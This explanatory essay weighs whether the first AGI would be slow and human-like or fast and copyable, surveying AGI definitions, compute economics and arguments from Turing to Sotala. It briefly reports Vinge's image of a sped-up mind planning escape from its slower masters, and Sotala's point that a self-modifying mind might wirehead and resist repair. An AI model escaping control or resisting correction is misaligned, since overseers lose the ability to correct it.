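# Would the First Artificial General Intelligence Resemble a Limited Human or a Fast, Copyable Machine?

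## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks, which people do with their minds rather than their hands. Forecasters disagree a great deal about when the first AGI will arrive, and also about what it would be like.

Two computer programs could both think like a person of low ability and make the same mistakes on the same questions. Each can hold a conversation, follow instructions and learn a simple job. One reasons slowly, forgets things, and costs more to run than a worker costs to employ. The other gets through a day's thought in minutes and keeps an exact record of what it has done, and its owner can start ten thousand copies of it in a morning. A single untimed exam would not reveal these differences.

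On the limited-human view, the first AGI would be a slow, costly program, and on the machine view it would be a quick, copyable one. On the uneven view, neither picture fits, because the first AGI would be far above humans at some tasks and near or below them at others.

### Quality, quantity and time

Whether the first AGI would resemble a limited human is really three questions, and a person can answer each differently without contradicting themselves.

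Thinkers differ in the quality of each step of thought, meaning how often their next inference is sound and how good their next idea is. A chess player who sees two moves ahead differs in this way from one who sees seven, however much time each has to play.

The quantity of thinking done is speed multiplied by the number of copies. If a program thinks ten times as fast as a person and its owner runs a thousand copies, those copies do 10,000 hours' worth of human thinking every hour, regardless of its quality. A thousand copies can read a thousand contracts in the time one copy takes to read one, which engineers call horizontal scaling. But extra copies help little with a long proof in which each step depends on the one before. Finishing that sooner takes more serial speed, the rate at which a single line of thought moves forward.

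In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) similarly distinguish quality from speed. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and leave processing speed off the list, partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They still want testers to measure speed, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours to make the same fix.

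The last question is how long AI would stay near the level of a limited human before passing it. Inspecting the first AGI couldn't settle this, because the answer depends on the pace of research. The first AGI may be dim and slow, but that will matter little if a much better one follows six months later.

Much apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One person might say that the first AGI will be like a rather slow apprentice, and another might reply that nobody can copy an apprentice. Both can be right, because the first is talking about quality and the second about quantity.

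### Where the bar sits

The answer also depends on what counts as AGI, and definitions vary widely. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". That definition rules out a slow AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later set a lower bar, "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", in an interview reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. A much stricter definition, one of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. OpenAI's president called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" while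 welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

The most useful attempt to impose order is a set of levels from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, went through nine earlier definitions and concluded that they mix two properties. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with humans. Generality is how many tasks it does that well. A chess engine has enormous performance and almost no generality. For AGI, Morris and colleagues count non-physical tasks only, but they insist on including the ability to learn new skills. They judge systems by what they can do, whatever the mechanism inside, so consciousness and human-like thinking are not requirements. For general systems, the levels above "No AI" look like this:

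| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems there in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | None |
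| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None |

Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues put that claim at the Emerging level. Agüera y Arcas still holds that view. He told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, "We got AGI when we started to have language."

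These choices nearly settle the question before anyone examines a machine. If AGI means the Emerging level, which sounds most like the limited human, then the first AGI has already been built, and it was a chatbot that millions of people could use at the same time. If AGI has to match the smartest humans, the limited-human view is false by definition. The question is still open only if AGI means something in between, and Morris and colleagues think their Competent level best matches most earlier uses of the term.

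Even a "Competent" AGI would have a combination of skills that no living person has. Above the Emerging level, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so English writing is measured against people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore write code like a typical programmer, translate like a typical translator and draft contracts like a typical lawyer.

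Other papers from the same company use different medians. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks, about as intelligent as a single person. It treats this as equivalent to Competent AGI, but the median human cannot program at all, so its bar is much lower for specialised skills. Burnell and colleagues would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. The word "unskilled", at the bottom of the scale, can also confuse readers because it refers to skill at a particular task, and a brilliant physicist can be an unskilled translator of Welsh. Emerging AGI therefore need not resemble a person of low general ability, since it only has to do each task as well as someone who never learned it.

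The levels also have gaps. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the test or what share of them a system has to pass, though they guess the share will be very high but below 100 percent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the scheme for not fully specifying how percentiles relate to levels. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme treats a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five grades of generality instead. Their objection matters here because a system at a given level on most tasks can be far above or below it on the rest. Genewein and colleagues accept this. Because current models are already superhuman in many respects, they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

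### Training once, running many times

The leading candidates for AGI have a large language model at their core. The way developers make and use such a model explains why quantity and quality can so easily vary independently.

A language model is a neural network, made of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and they store what the model has learned. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word.

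Training sets the weights. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that error slightly less likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then show the model good examples and reward outputs they want, such as a correct proof or working code. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

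The unit of computing used here is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training the model Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A computer doing a trillion operations per second would take about 16 million years to do that many.

Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in text, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. The text it can take into account at once is its context window, which holds the user's request, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far. The weights normally stay fixed during inference. Developers update them after release through further rounds of training. A model can use a fact that someone gave it ten minutes ago because the fact is still in the window, but the conversation leaves nothing in the weights. Two copies of a model therefore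 have the same weights and differ only in the text in their context windows.

Training a model takes a lot of compute but happens once. Inference takes much less, and can happen anywhere the weights fit on the chips. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses round figures from an earlier generation of models: about 10 trillion tokens of training text, with each training token taking around three times as much compute as a token at inference. If such a training run lasts 100 days, the same chips could process 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million every second. At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that is enough for roughly 70,000 copies at once. Real systems fall short of this because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train on it. But the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of tens of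 thousands for a developer with a new model to be limited to one or two copies.

*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, an essay on the forum LessWrong from the time of GPT-4, generalises the point. If developers improve models by making them bigger and training them on more text, the chips used for a more expensive training run can run more copies of the resulting model than the chips from a less expensive run could. A bigger model needs more computation per token, but the number of chips needed for training grows faster because the model is also trained on more text. Those chips become available to run copies once training ends.

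A greater quantity of reasoning can also improve the quality of an answer to some extent. Bengio and colleagues report that many recent gains came from reasoning systems, models that write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model's weights don't change during this process. It does better because it uses more tokens on the problem, much as a middling student does better with a weekend than with an hour. So a good answer does not prove that each step behind it was good. Extra steps cannot make up for every lack of ability, and how far they can is one of the main points on which the limited-human and machine views disagree.

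### What hangs on the answer

Forecasters care because the character of the first AGI decides how much warning the world gets and how much changes when it arrives.

If the limited-human view is right on every count, the first AGI will cost more than the worker it could replace, few organisations will run it, and governments and employers will have time to watch it improve. How much time they have depends on how fast the cost falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a first AGI costing sixteen times a worker's wage would match the wage after two years and cost a sixteenth of it after four.

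On the machine view, the change comes with the first AGI or soon after. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) observe in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that the stock of AI chips can double every year, while the human population cannot. If AI could fully substitute for workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it. The argument depends mostly on that condition, but the AI workers would only have to be good enough to do the job, not clever. Morris and colleagues likewise expect that merely Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change".

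The LessWrong essay gives a reason to doubt that the limited-human view is the reassuring one and the machine view the alarming one. It estimates that the world could run any model it could afford to train at 23 million tokens per second or more, far more than the seconds of thinking that human AI researchers do each second. AI could therefore overtake people's total contribution to AI research while an average token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thinking. The early work would consist of many small, unremarkable steps, most of which a human could read and check. This would also give people a kind of warning, but only because the copies would be numerous and mediocre.

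The essay acknowledges that this depends on whether numbers and speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If they cannot, people would keep doing most AI research until a model became good enough, and AI would then pull ahead by a huge margin with little warning.

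## The case for a slow, limited, human-like beginning

Hardly anyone defends every part of the limited-human view. The case for it comes from four separate arguments, and their proponents mostly disagreed about the rest. Two concern the quality of the first AGI's thinking, one concerns whether it could use the speed and precision of the computer it runs on, and one concerns how many copies of it there would be. Since none of the arguments depends on the others, the view can be partly right.

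### Weak versions come first

The first working example of a technology is usually a bad one. The Wright brothers' first powered flight covered 120 feet. If general intelligence is like other inventions, a weak general mind should come before a strong one.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write a program for an adult mind by hand. He doubted that it would need more than a billion binary digits. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. To save time, he suggested writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then build another and keep the better one. Turing compared this to evolution but expected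 it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that fixes it.

Turing warned that we "cannot expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt". He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also thought that a taught machine would make human-like mistakes that nobody had programmed in, because learned processes never give completely certain results. On this view, the first general machine mind would learn poorly and make mistakes. But he did not say how long these limits would last, and he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in every purely intellectual field.

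The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the argument its modern form in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. He added that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would affect the economy and military power almost as much. Together, these premises imply that AI will transform the world in stages. The economist Robin Hanson had defended an even more gradual picture in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he compared the coming of AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

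The name "slow takeoff" for Christiano's position is misleading, because he claims that progress will be smooth, and smooth progress can be very fast. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong post, argues that readers will take the phrase to mean that powerful AI is a long way off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, went through the essay almost line by line in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that there is always some precursor, but denied that a precursor with nineteen of the twenty crucial ideas must have anything like 95 percent of the ability or the impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but could not have powered anything. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's design, yet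 they have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon.

Christiano argued that the chimpanzee example is different because evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, and he said people tend to improve steadily what they aim at directly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He replied that evolution found a small change that opened up a huge range of abilities at once, so such changes exist and AI developers might find one too. He conceded that systems built like GPT-3 follow the gradual path somewhat more than evolution did.

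In quality of thought, later developments look more like what Christiano described. General chatbots were mediocre before they were good, and by the low standard that Agüera y Arcas prefers, one of the mediocre ones was the first AGI.

The argument gives much less support to the rest of the limited-human view. We can't infer how a first version compares with a person from the fact that it is worse than later versions. ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, was dreadful by later standards, but it could do about 5,000 additions a second in 1945. The first AGI could likewise be worse than all its successors and still be much faster than any human.

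### A mind that cannot reach its own machinery

Turing assumed, as seems natural, that a thinking computer would at least be good at arithmetic. He wrote that "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would at once give away a man pretending to be a machine. In his sample conversation, the player waits half a minute before answering an addition problem and gets it slightly wrong. When the player is a machine, Turing meant the delay and the error as a trick to fool the questioner.

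Near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds, logic and self-reference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. He reasoned that your neurons do an enormous amount of computation, but you cannot load your grocery bill into them and read off the total. You add with concepts, and each concept brings many associations with it. The number two comes with the word "couple", the dots on a domino, the idea of evenness and much else. In his view, a program that thought with such concepts would be slowed by their associations in every sum, and it would have no more access to its underlying circuits than you have to your neurons.

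The premises are that intelligent thought happens at a high level of description, and that processes at that level cannot inspect or use the low level. The conclusion is that a thinking program would not automatically have a computer's speed and exactness.

The premises have held up well. A language model runs on chips that do trillions of operations a second, but it can't directly use those operations to do arithmetic in its reasoning. It receives numbers as tokens, like any other text. For each token it produces, it makes one pass through its network, which is enough to recall facts and apply simple rules but not to do a long calculation. It recalls that three sevens are twenty-one much as a schoolchild does. If it has to give the remainder when one number of several hundred digits is divided by another, without written working or tools, it will almost certainly be wrong.

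An AGI that was bad at arithmetic could be given a calculator. Hofstadter anticipated this reply and said that the result would perform like a person with a pocket calculator, with a reliable but mindless part and an intelligent but fallible part, and that nobody could rely on the combination. He was right that the intelligent part can enter the wrong sum, but he underrated the combination. A person has to press keys and read a display, while a program can send a calculation to another program and get the answer in milliseconds. A model that can write and run code can also sort a million records or search a library for a phrase. People can use computers for these things too, but their connection to the computer is much slower.

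Slow addition also doesn't imply slow thinking. Hofstadter's argument is about which operations the high level can use, and it doesn't show that the high level itself should run at a human pace. If engineers doubled the speed of every circuit, the system would process its concepts, with all their associations, twice as fast.

Another of Hofstadter's speculations on the same list, that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone, has turned out to be wrong. He thought only programs with general intelligence would play that well, and that they might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had played Garry Kasparov that events had thoroughly disproved this. Deep Blue could not have explained what checkmate was. Davis still thought Hofstadter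 was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won that match by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that a great skill has to grow out of general thought, when engineers could build it separately. This is also the point of the calculator reply about addition, and engineers can connect a separately built skill to a program that thinks.

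### Learning from people

Language models are the basis for an argument that neither Turing nor Hofstadter could have made. An AI that gets its ability from copying people may not keep improving quickly once it reaches human level. This casts doubt on the argument, often made by forecasters, that an AI improving quickly as it approaches human level should continue to do so beyond it because there is nothing special about human ability.

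Pre-training teaches a model to predict human text, so a perfect predictor that read half of a weak student's essay would finish it as the student would, mistakes included. More text and bigger networks improve the predictions, but the model is still predicting human text. On this argument, progress from pre-training should slow down near the level of the best human writing. Anyone who extrapolates from GPT-2 and GPT-4 to far above human level is therefore mistaken, because that trend measures how well models predict what humans write.

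The argument applies only to abilities that a model picks up from text, such as knowing the law or giving business advice. Abilities that belong to the training process, such as finding patterns in data, aren't limited to human level, because the model didn't get them by copying anyone.

Even if the argument is entirely right, it supports only part of the limited-human view. The ceiling is at the level of experts, and a model learns from experts in every field. A system stuck just below that ceiling might be unreliable and might lack whatever lets people have really new ideas, but it would still know more than any person alive. The ceiling limits only the quality of its work, so it could also run very fast and in many copies.

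One objection is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A person can easily make a web page that lists large numbers followed by their prime factors, by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model that reads each number first and has to predict its factors must solve a much harder problem. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require abilities well beyond those of the people who wrote it. This is correct, but real models are far from perfect prediction, and with limited computation for each token they will never factor very large numbers in a single pass. The objection shows that imitation has no sharp limit at human level, but it doesn't show that imitation can go far beyond that level in practice.

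A better objection is that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This rewards correct answers, whether or not a human would have reached them the same way. If the model finds a method better than any in its training text, the reward strengthens that method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through competition mathematics from rewards for correct final answers, without human-written solutions to copy in that stage. Game-playing programs had surpassed their human teachers in this way years earlier. By 2026 AI systems were settling mathematical questions that people had left open for decades, which suggests that they were doing more than imitating.

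Reinforcement learning, however, needs a way to check the model's work. A computer can check a proof, run a program against tests or determine who won a game. Advice to a government, or a company plan that will take ten years to succeed or fail, is much harder to score. Developers can ask people to judge such work, but then human judgement again limits the model, because it learns to produce what the judges approve of. They can also let a model think for longer and train the next one on its improved answers, but nobody knows how much this can improve models on tasks where answers can't be checked. So the imitation argument is now much weaker for mathematics and programming than for strategy and judgement.

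### Barely affordable

The last argument is economic. If a lack of computing power is what holds AGI back and several companies are racing to build it, the winner will build it as soon as its hardware is barely sufficient, using methods that nobody has yet had time to make efficient. The first AGI would then tie up a large share of the company's computers, run slowly, and exist in very few copies.

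Turing noted in 1950 that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He called this a margin of safety that could cover losses of speed elsewhere. The cost argument is that these losses may exceed the margin. If a program needs 10,000 sequential machine steps to do what a nerve cell does in one, a machine whose steps are a thousand times faster would run at a tenth of human speed.

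Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, comes closest to holding this view. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that cost will constrain any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material. He said that the principle enthusiasts rely on, that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, holds only for a computer with unlimited memory and time. When time is limited, he claimed, two very different kinds of hardware cannot do the same thinking equally well, and the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on something very like human tissue. He said that growing such tissue would be very expensive, and that making a human in nine months would be cheaper.

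Kelly is right that the principle ignores time, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Two machines can differ in speed without the silicon one being slower, and he offers no measurements to show that it would be. An AGI also needs only to do what humans can do, so a more efficient method than human thinking would serve just as well. His argument is strongest against projects that copy the brain itself.

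The best immediate reply to the cost argument is that the chips needed to train a model can run many copies of it. The argument also assumes that hardware is the last thing needed for AGI. If the last thing needed is an idea, the chips will already exist when somebody has it, and the first AGI could be cheap from the start.

One version of the argument still holds. Extra reasoning improves a model's answers, so a company in a hurry could reach AGI by using enormous amounts of computation on every task, perhaps running a hundred attempts and keeping the best. It would have to pay for that computation each time the system was used, however large its training budget. Such an AGI might well be slow and cost more than the expert it replaces. How likely this is depends on actual running costs.

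### Kelly's wider attack

Kelly also thought there was no evidence for the five assumptions he saw behind the fear of superhuman AI: that AI is getting smarter exponentially, that we will give it general-purpose intelligence like our own, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence has no limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

Kelly's main complaint is that people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with mice near the bottom and geniuses near the top. He sees many separate abilities. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and a calculator beats everybody at arithmetic. He also denies that humans have general-purpose minds, because ours evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. Engineering always involves trade-offs, he argues, so a machine that does everything will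 do each thing worse than a specialised one. He says that every known physical quantity is finite, and asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies above us.

Some of these arguments have aged badly. General language models have replaced many of the specialised programs that once translated, summarised or completed code, though a dedicated chess engine still beats them at chess. Machines are also proving things that humans could not, which makes it hard to believe that human ability in mathematics is the maximum possible. Kelly is right that no intelligence can skip slow experiments on living cells, but this concerns how much an AGI would achieve rather than what it would be like.

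Kelly is hard to cite in support of the limited-human view because he expected AI minds to be alien, far beyond us in some respects and behind us in others. If he is right that silicon produces unhuman thinking, there is no particular reason to expect the first AGI to have human limits.

### What the view predicts

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes over twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, so the change would be obvious. A jump from ordinary growth straight to doubling in a year would refute his argument. However, the prediction concerns whether AGI arrives gradually, and it could also come true in a world full of fast, copyable machines.

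Hofstadter's speculation is easier to check. If he is right, a system without tools or space to write out its working should add and count about as badly as a person. Researchers could then give the tools back and measure how much of the weakness remains. If very little does, he was right about how minds work, but the point has no practical importance.

If imitation holds models near human level, they should plateau around the level of good experts on tasks that computers can't grade, but keep improving on tasks that computers can. Long-range planning and original work in the humanities would be reasonable areas to test this. Steady improvement far beyond experts in those areas would count against the argument, if anyone could recognise it.

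The cost argument gives the clearest test. When a system first meets whatever standard people have agreed on, someone should record how long it takes to do a typical task, how much it costs to do an hour's worth of human work, and how many copies its developer's chips could run. If the limited-human view is right, the first two numbers will be high and the third will be low. If the system can do a person's daily work in an hour for a few dollars, and thousands of copies can run at once, the view is wrong about speed and cost, even if the work is no better than an average clerk's.

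## The case for a fast machine that can be copied

The first AGI would not have to be clever to outwork a person. Suppose it is exactly as good as an average office clerk, mistakes included. Supporters of the machine view argue that it would still get far more done than the clerk:

1. The first AGI is a mind of roughly human ability that exists as software.
2. People can run software faster, copy it, pause it, and restore it from a saved state.
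3. None of this requires the software to think any better.
4. So the first AGI can get more done than a human of the same ability.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a strong version of this case. It lists advantages a machine could have even without better quality of thought, including thinking tens of thousands of times faster than humans, going without sleep, and making copies of itself. But the page is about what the laws of physics permit, and the first AGI may be nowhere near those limits.

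### Testing the steps

People who doubt that a mind could exist as software usually doubt that software could be conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists the possibility that only living tissue could support subjective experience, along with the reply that such a rule would be implausibly parochial. The machine view doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, since Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI do not require consciousness.

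A better objection is that an AGI might depend on its particular hardware. Genewein and colleagues attribute the advantages of digital minds to our knowing their full code, which any powerful enough digital computer can run. That would not be true of a machine whose learning depended on the physical quirks of one chip. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed analog machines of this kind because they could use much less energy. He calls this "mortal computation", since what the machine has learned dies with the hardware. An AGI like that would be almost as hard to copy as a person. But no leading AI system works this way, so the first step of the argument seems sound.

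The second step combines operations with very different requirements. Copying, pausing and restoring a program take little more than storage space. Running the copy takes another set of chips, and running anything faster takes better chips or a more efficient program. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered the possibility that the first sufficiently advanced AI will be very slow while already using a large fraction of all available computing power. He could not rule this out, but he doubted that it would stay slow, because a program that uses hardware inefficiently has the most to gain from better algorithms.

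He also thought such an AI could hardly be so slow that its researchers got too bored to work on it. The use of reinforcement learning supports this point, because a model has to attempt enormous numbers of problems, and a developer whose system took a month over each one would never finish training it. The way developers now build AI therefore limits how slow the first AGI can be, though it could still be slower than a person.

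The third step is true of copying and speed, but supporters often add advantages that break the restriction. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) imagine a million copies of an AGI with a cancer specialist's knowledge. They expect the copies to work day and night, have something like photographic memory, cost far less than humans, and be much better at logical thinking. Better logic is better thinking, so it doesn't belong in this argument. The claim of low cost contradicts the economic case for a limited AGI. An AGI with the mind of an average clerk is only sure to work day and night and have such a memory if its hardware and storage allow it.

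The conclusion also depends on how much of a job consists of thinking. Yudkowsky points out that high-energy physicists wait years for particle accelerators, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Mathematicians, by contrast, are limited almost entirely by thought. To judge other fields, he suggests looking at whether their instruments sit idle. Astronomers would never leave a big telescope unused on a clear night, but most laboratories close in the evening, so he infers that they are short of researchers' time rather than instruments. This test is not fully reliable, since labs also close because nobody is there to move the samples, which a program without hands could not do either.

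More thinking also helps little when the data run out. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes an argument that the world's unpredictability limits the value of intelligence. Forecasting the weather further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, so a forecaster who spends a thousand hours on today's readings will not predict much further ahead than one who spends ten. Sotala replies that such limits exist but that humans may be nowhere near them. That reply applies more to an AI that is smarter than people than to one that only thinks faster.

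So the conclusion holds for programming, translation, reading contracts and much other office work, if the hardware is available. It gets weaker the more a job involves waiting for physical events.

### From Good to Bostrom

The best-known early discussion, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), relied much more on the quality of a machine's thinking than on speed or copies. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, was replying in part to B. V. Bowden, who had joked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that for double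 the cost, a figure he guessed, it would probably be ultraintelligent and could then design better machines than people could.

Copying seems to offer a better answer to Bowden, since each human brain has to be educated from the beginning. But copying would not have helped much in 1965. Good estimated that simulating all the neurons of a man would cost a hundred billion dollars, or ten dollars for each artificial neuron, and a second machine would have needed its own artificial neurons. Copying became a strong argument only when training was the expensive part of an AI and its owner could reuse the hardware.

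Good also recognized that a machine with fast components could still think slowly. He expected computers to have a pulse rate about a million times that of the brain, but he estimated that the cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, which all work at once. On those figures, a single processor that imitated the neurons one after another would run 5,000 times slower than the brain. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a vast number of things in parallel, though he allowed that more reliable parts might make this unnecessary.

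In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) focused on speed. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one of their weeks, you would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. He called a human-level mind running at such speeds "weak superhumanity", and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. "Strong superhumanity" would take a better mind, and he illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever understand anything the way a person does.

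Vinge also considered the slow AGI of the limited-human view. He thought people could perhaps run human-level intelligence on weak hardware if they would accept an artificial being that was "literally slow", but he called this farfetched. He expected so many false starts in developing the software that computers would be substantially more powerful than brains by the time it worked. The case for a slow AGI depends on the opposite prediction, that the software will work before computers are that powerful.

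In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance beats that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly smarter. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, Bostrom held that each is good at different tasks but that any of them could eventually produce the others.

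The guide adds that greater speed is usually more useful than greater numbers. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. In Bostrom's terms, the machine view is that the first AGI would be partway to speed and collective superintelligence but no closer to quality superintelligence. It might not be far along, since ten thousand copies of an average clerk would be equivalent to a large office, and large offices already exist.

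Bostrom also listed ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerves carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while optical signals travel between processors at the speed of light. These comparisons are between components, so Good's caution applies. Bostrom conceded that, when he was writing, the brain still compared favourably with digital computers in total computing power.

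### Sotala's survey

The fullest early list of digital minds' advantages is in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) by Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki. Sotala separates intelligence from "optimization power", an agent's overall ability to achieve its goals, which also depends on its allies and resources. This distinction suits the machine view because it allows two equally intelligent minds to differ enormously in what they get done. He sorts the advantages into four groups.

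Sotala first argues that once a digital mind has a computer roughly equal to a brain, every further improvement in the computer is an advantage over humans, who cannot upgrade their brains. Even a mind that is only 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month every year. Chips have lately improved more in how much they do at once than in how fast they do one thing, so extra hardware may not speed up a single line of thought. Sotala thinks it could still let a mind follow several lines of thought at once, or take more into account in a decision.

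The second group is self-improvement. A mind with access to its own code could replace one of its algorithms with a better one from a published paper. To show how much algorithms can matter, Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. A digital mind could also give itself new mental modules, which are specialised parts like the ones that let people recognise faces without effort. One possibility is a "codic cortex" that perceives the structure of computer code as directly as we see colours.

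The machine could also change its own motivation to get rid of boredom and procrastination. This is risky because a mind that can edit its motives may make itself believe it has achieved its goals when it hasn't. This is called wireheading, and a mind that does it may not want to be repaired.

The third group, co-operation, includes copying. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to the estimate Sotala used, and many jobs then required years of further training. An extra copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Many human groups fail because each member leaves the work to the others, expecting to benefit anyway. Copies that all had the same goal and no interests of their own would gain nothing by shirking. Copies that shared the same concepts would also misunderstand each other less, and if skills came in separable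 modules, one mind could learn accounting and pass it to all the rest.

The last group is human handicaps that a machine might lack. People faced with a hard question tend to answer an easier one without noticing. Asked how much a company will grow in five years, they report how fast it has been growing. They also assume that other minds work like human minds, and hold beliefs because they are popular or flattering. Sotala suggests that an AGI might never have such biases. This part of the survey has dated most, because he was writing before language models. A system that learns from human text can learn human errors from it, so developers would have to work to make it free of bias.

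Sotala argues that AGI would offer more than companies, governments and universities, which already pool the work of thousands of minds, because organisations can add people but cannot make any of them think faster. Sotala adds that organisations get less efficient as they grow, and that small groups inside them divert them to their own ends. The argument about speed is convincing, but the one about efficiency assumes that copies would co-operate better than colleagues do, which depends on their design.

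### Which advantages would come first

Fourteen years later, Genewein and colleagues published a shorter list, which includes only advantages that grow as computers improve. Two of these are faster input and output and faster internal processing, and they note that language models can already take in several books in seconds. An AI can also have far more working memory than a human and memorise far more, and existing models have memorised large parts of the internet. Substrate independence means that an AI can move to a different computer, perhaps even while it is running. Lossless replication means that both the program and its memories can be copied, so a copy starts with all of the original's experience.

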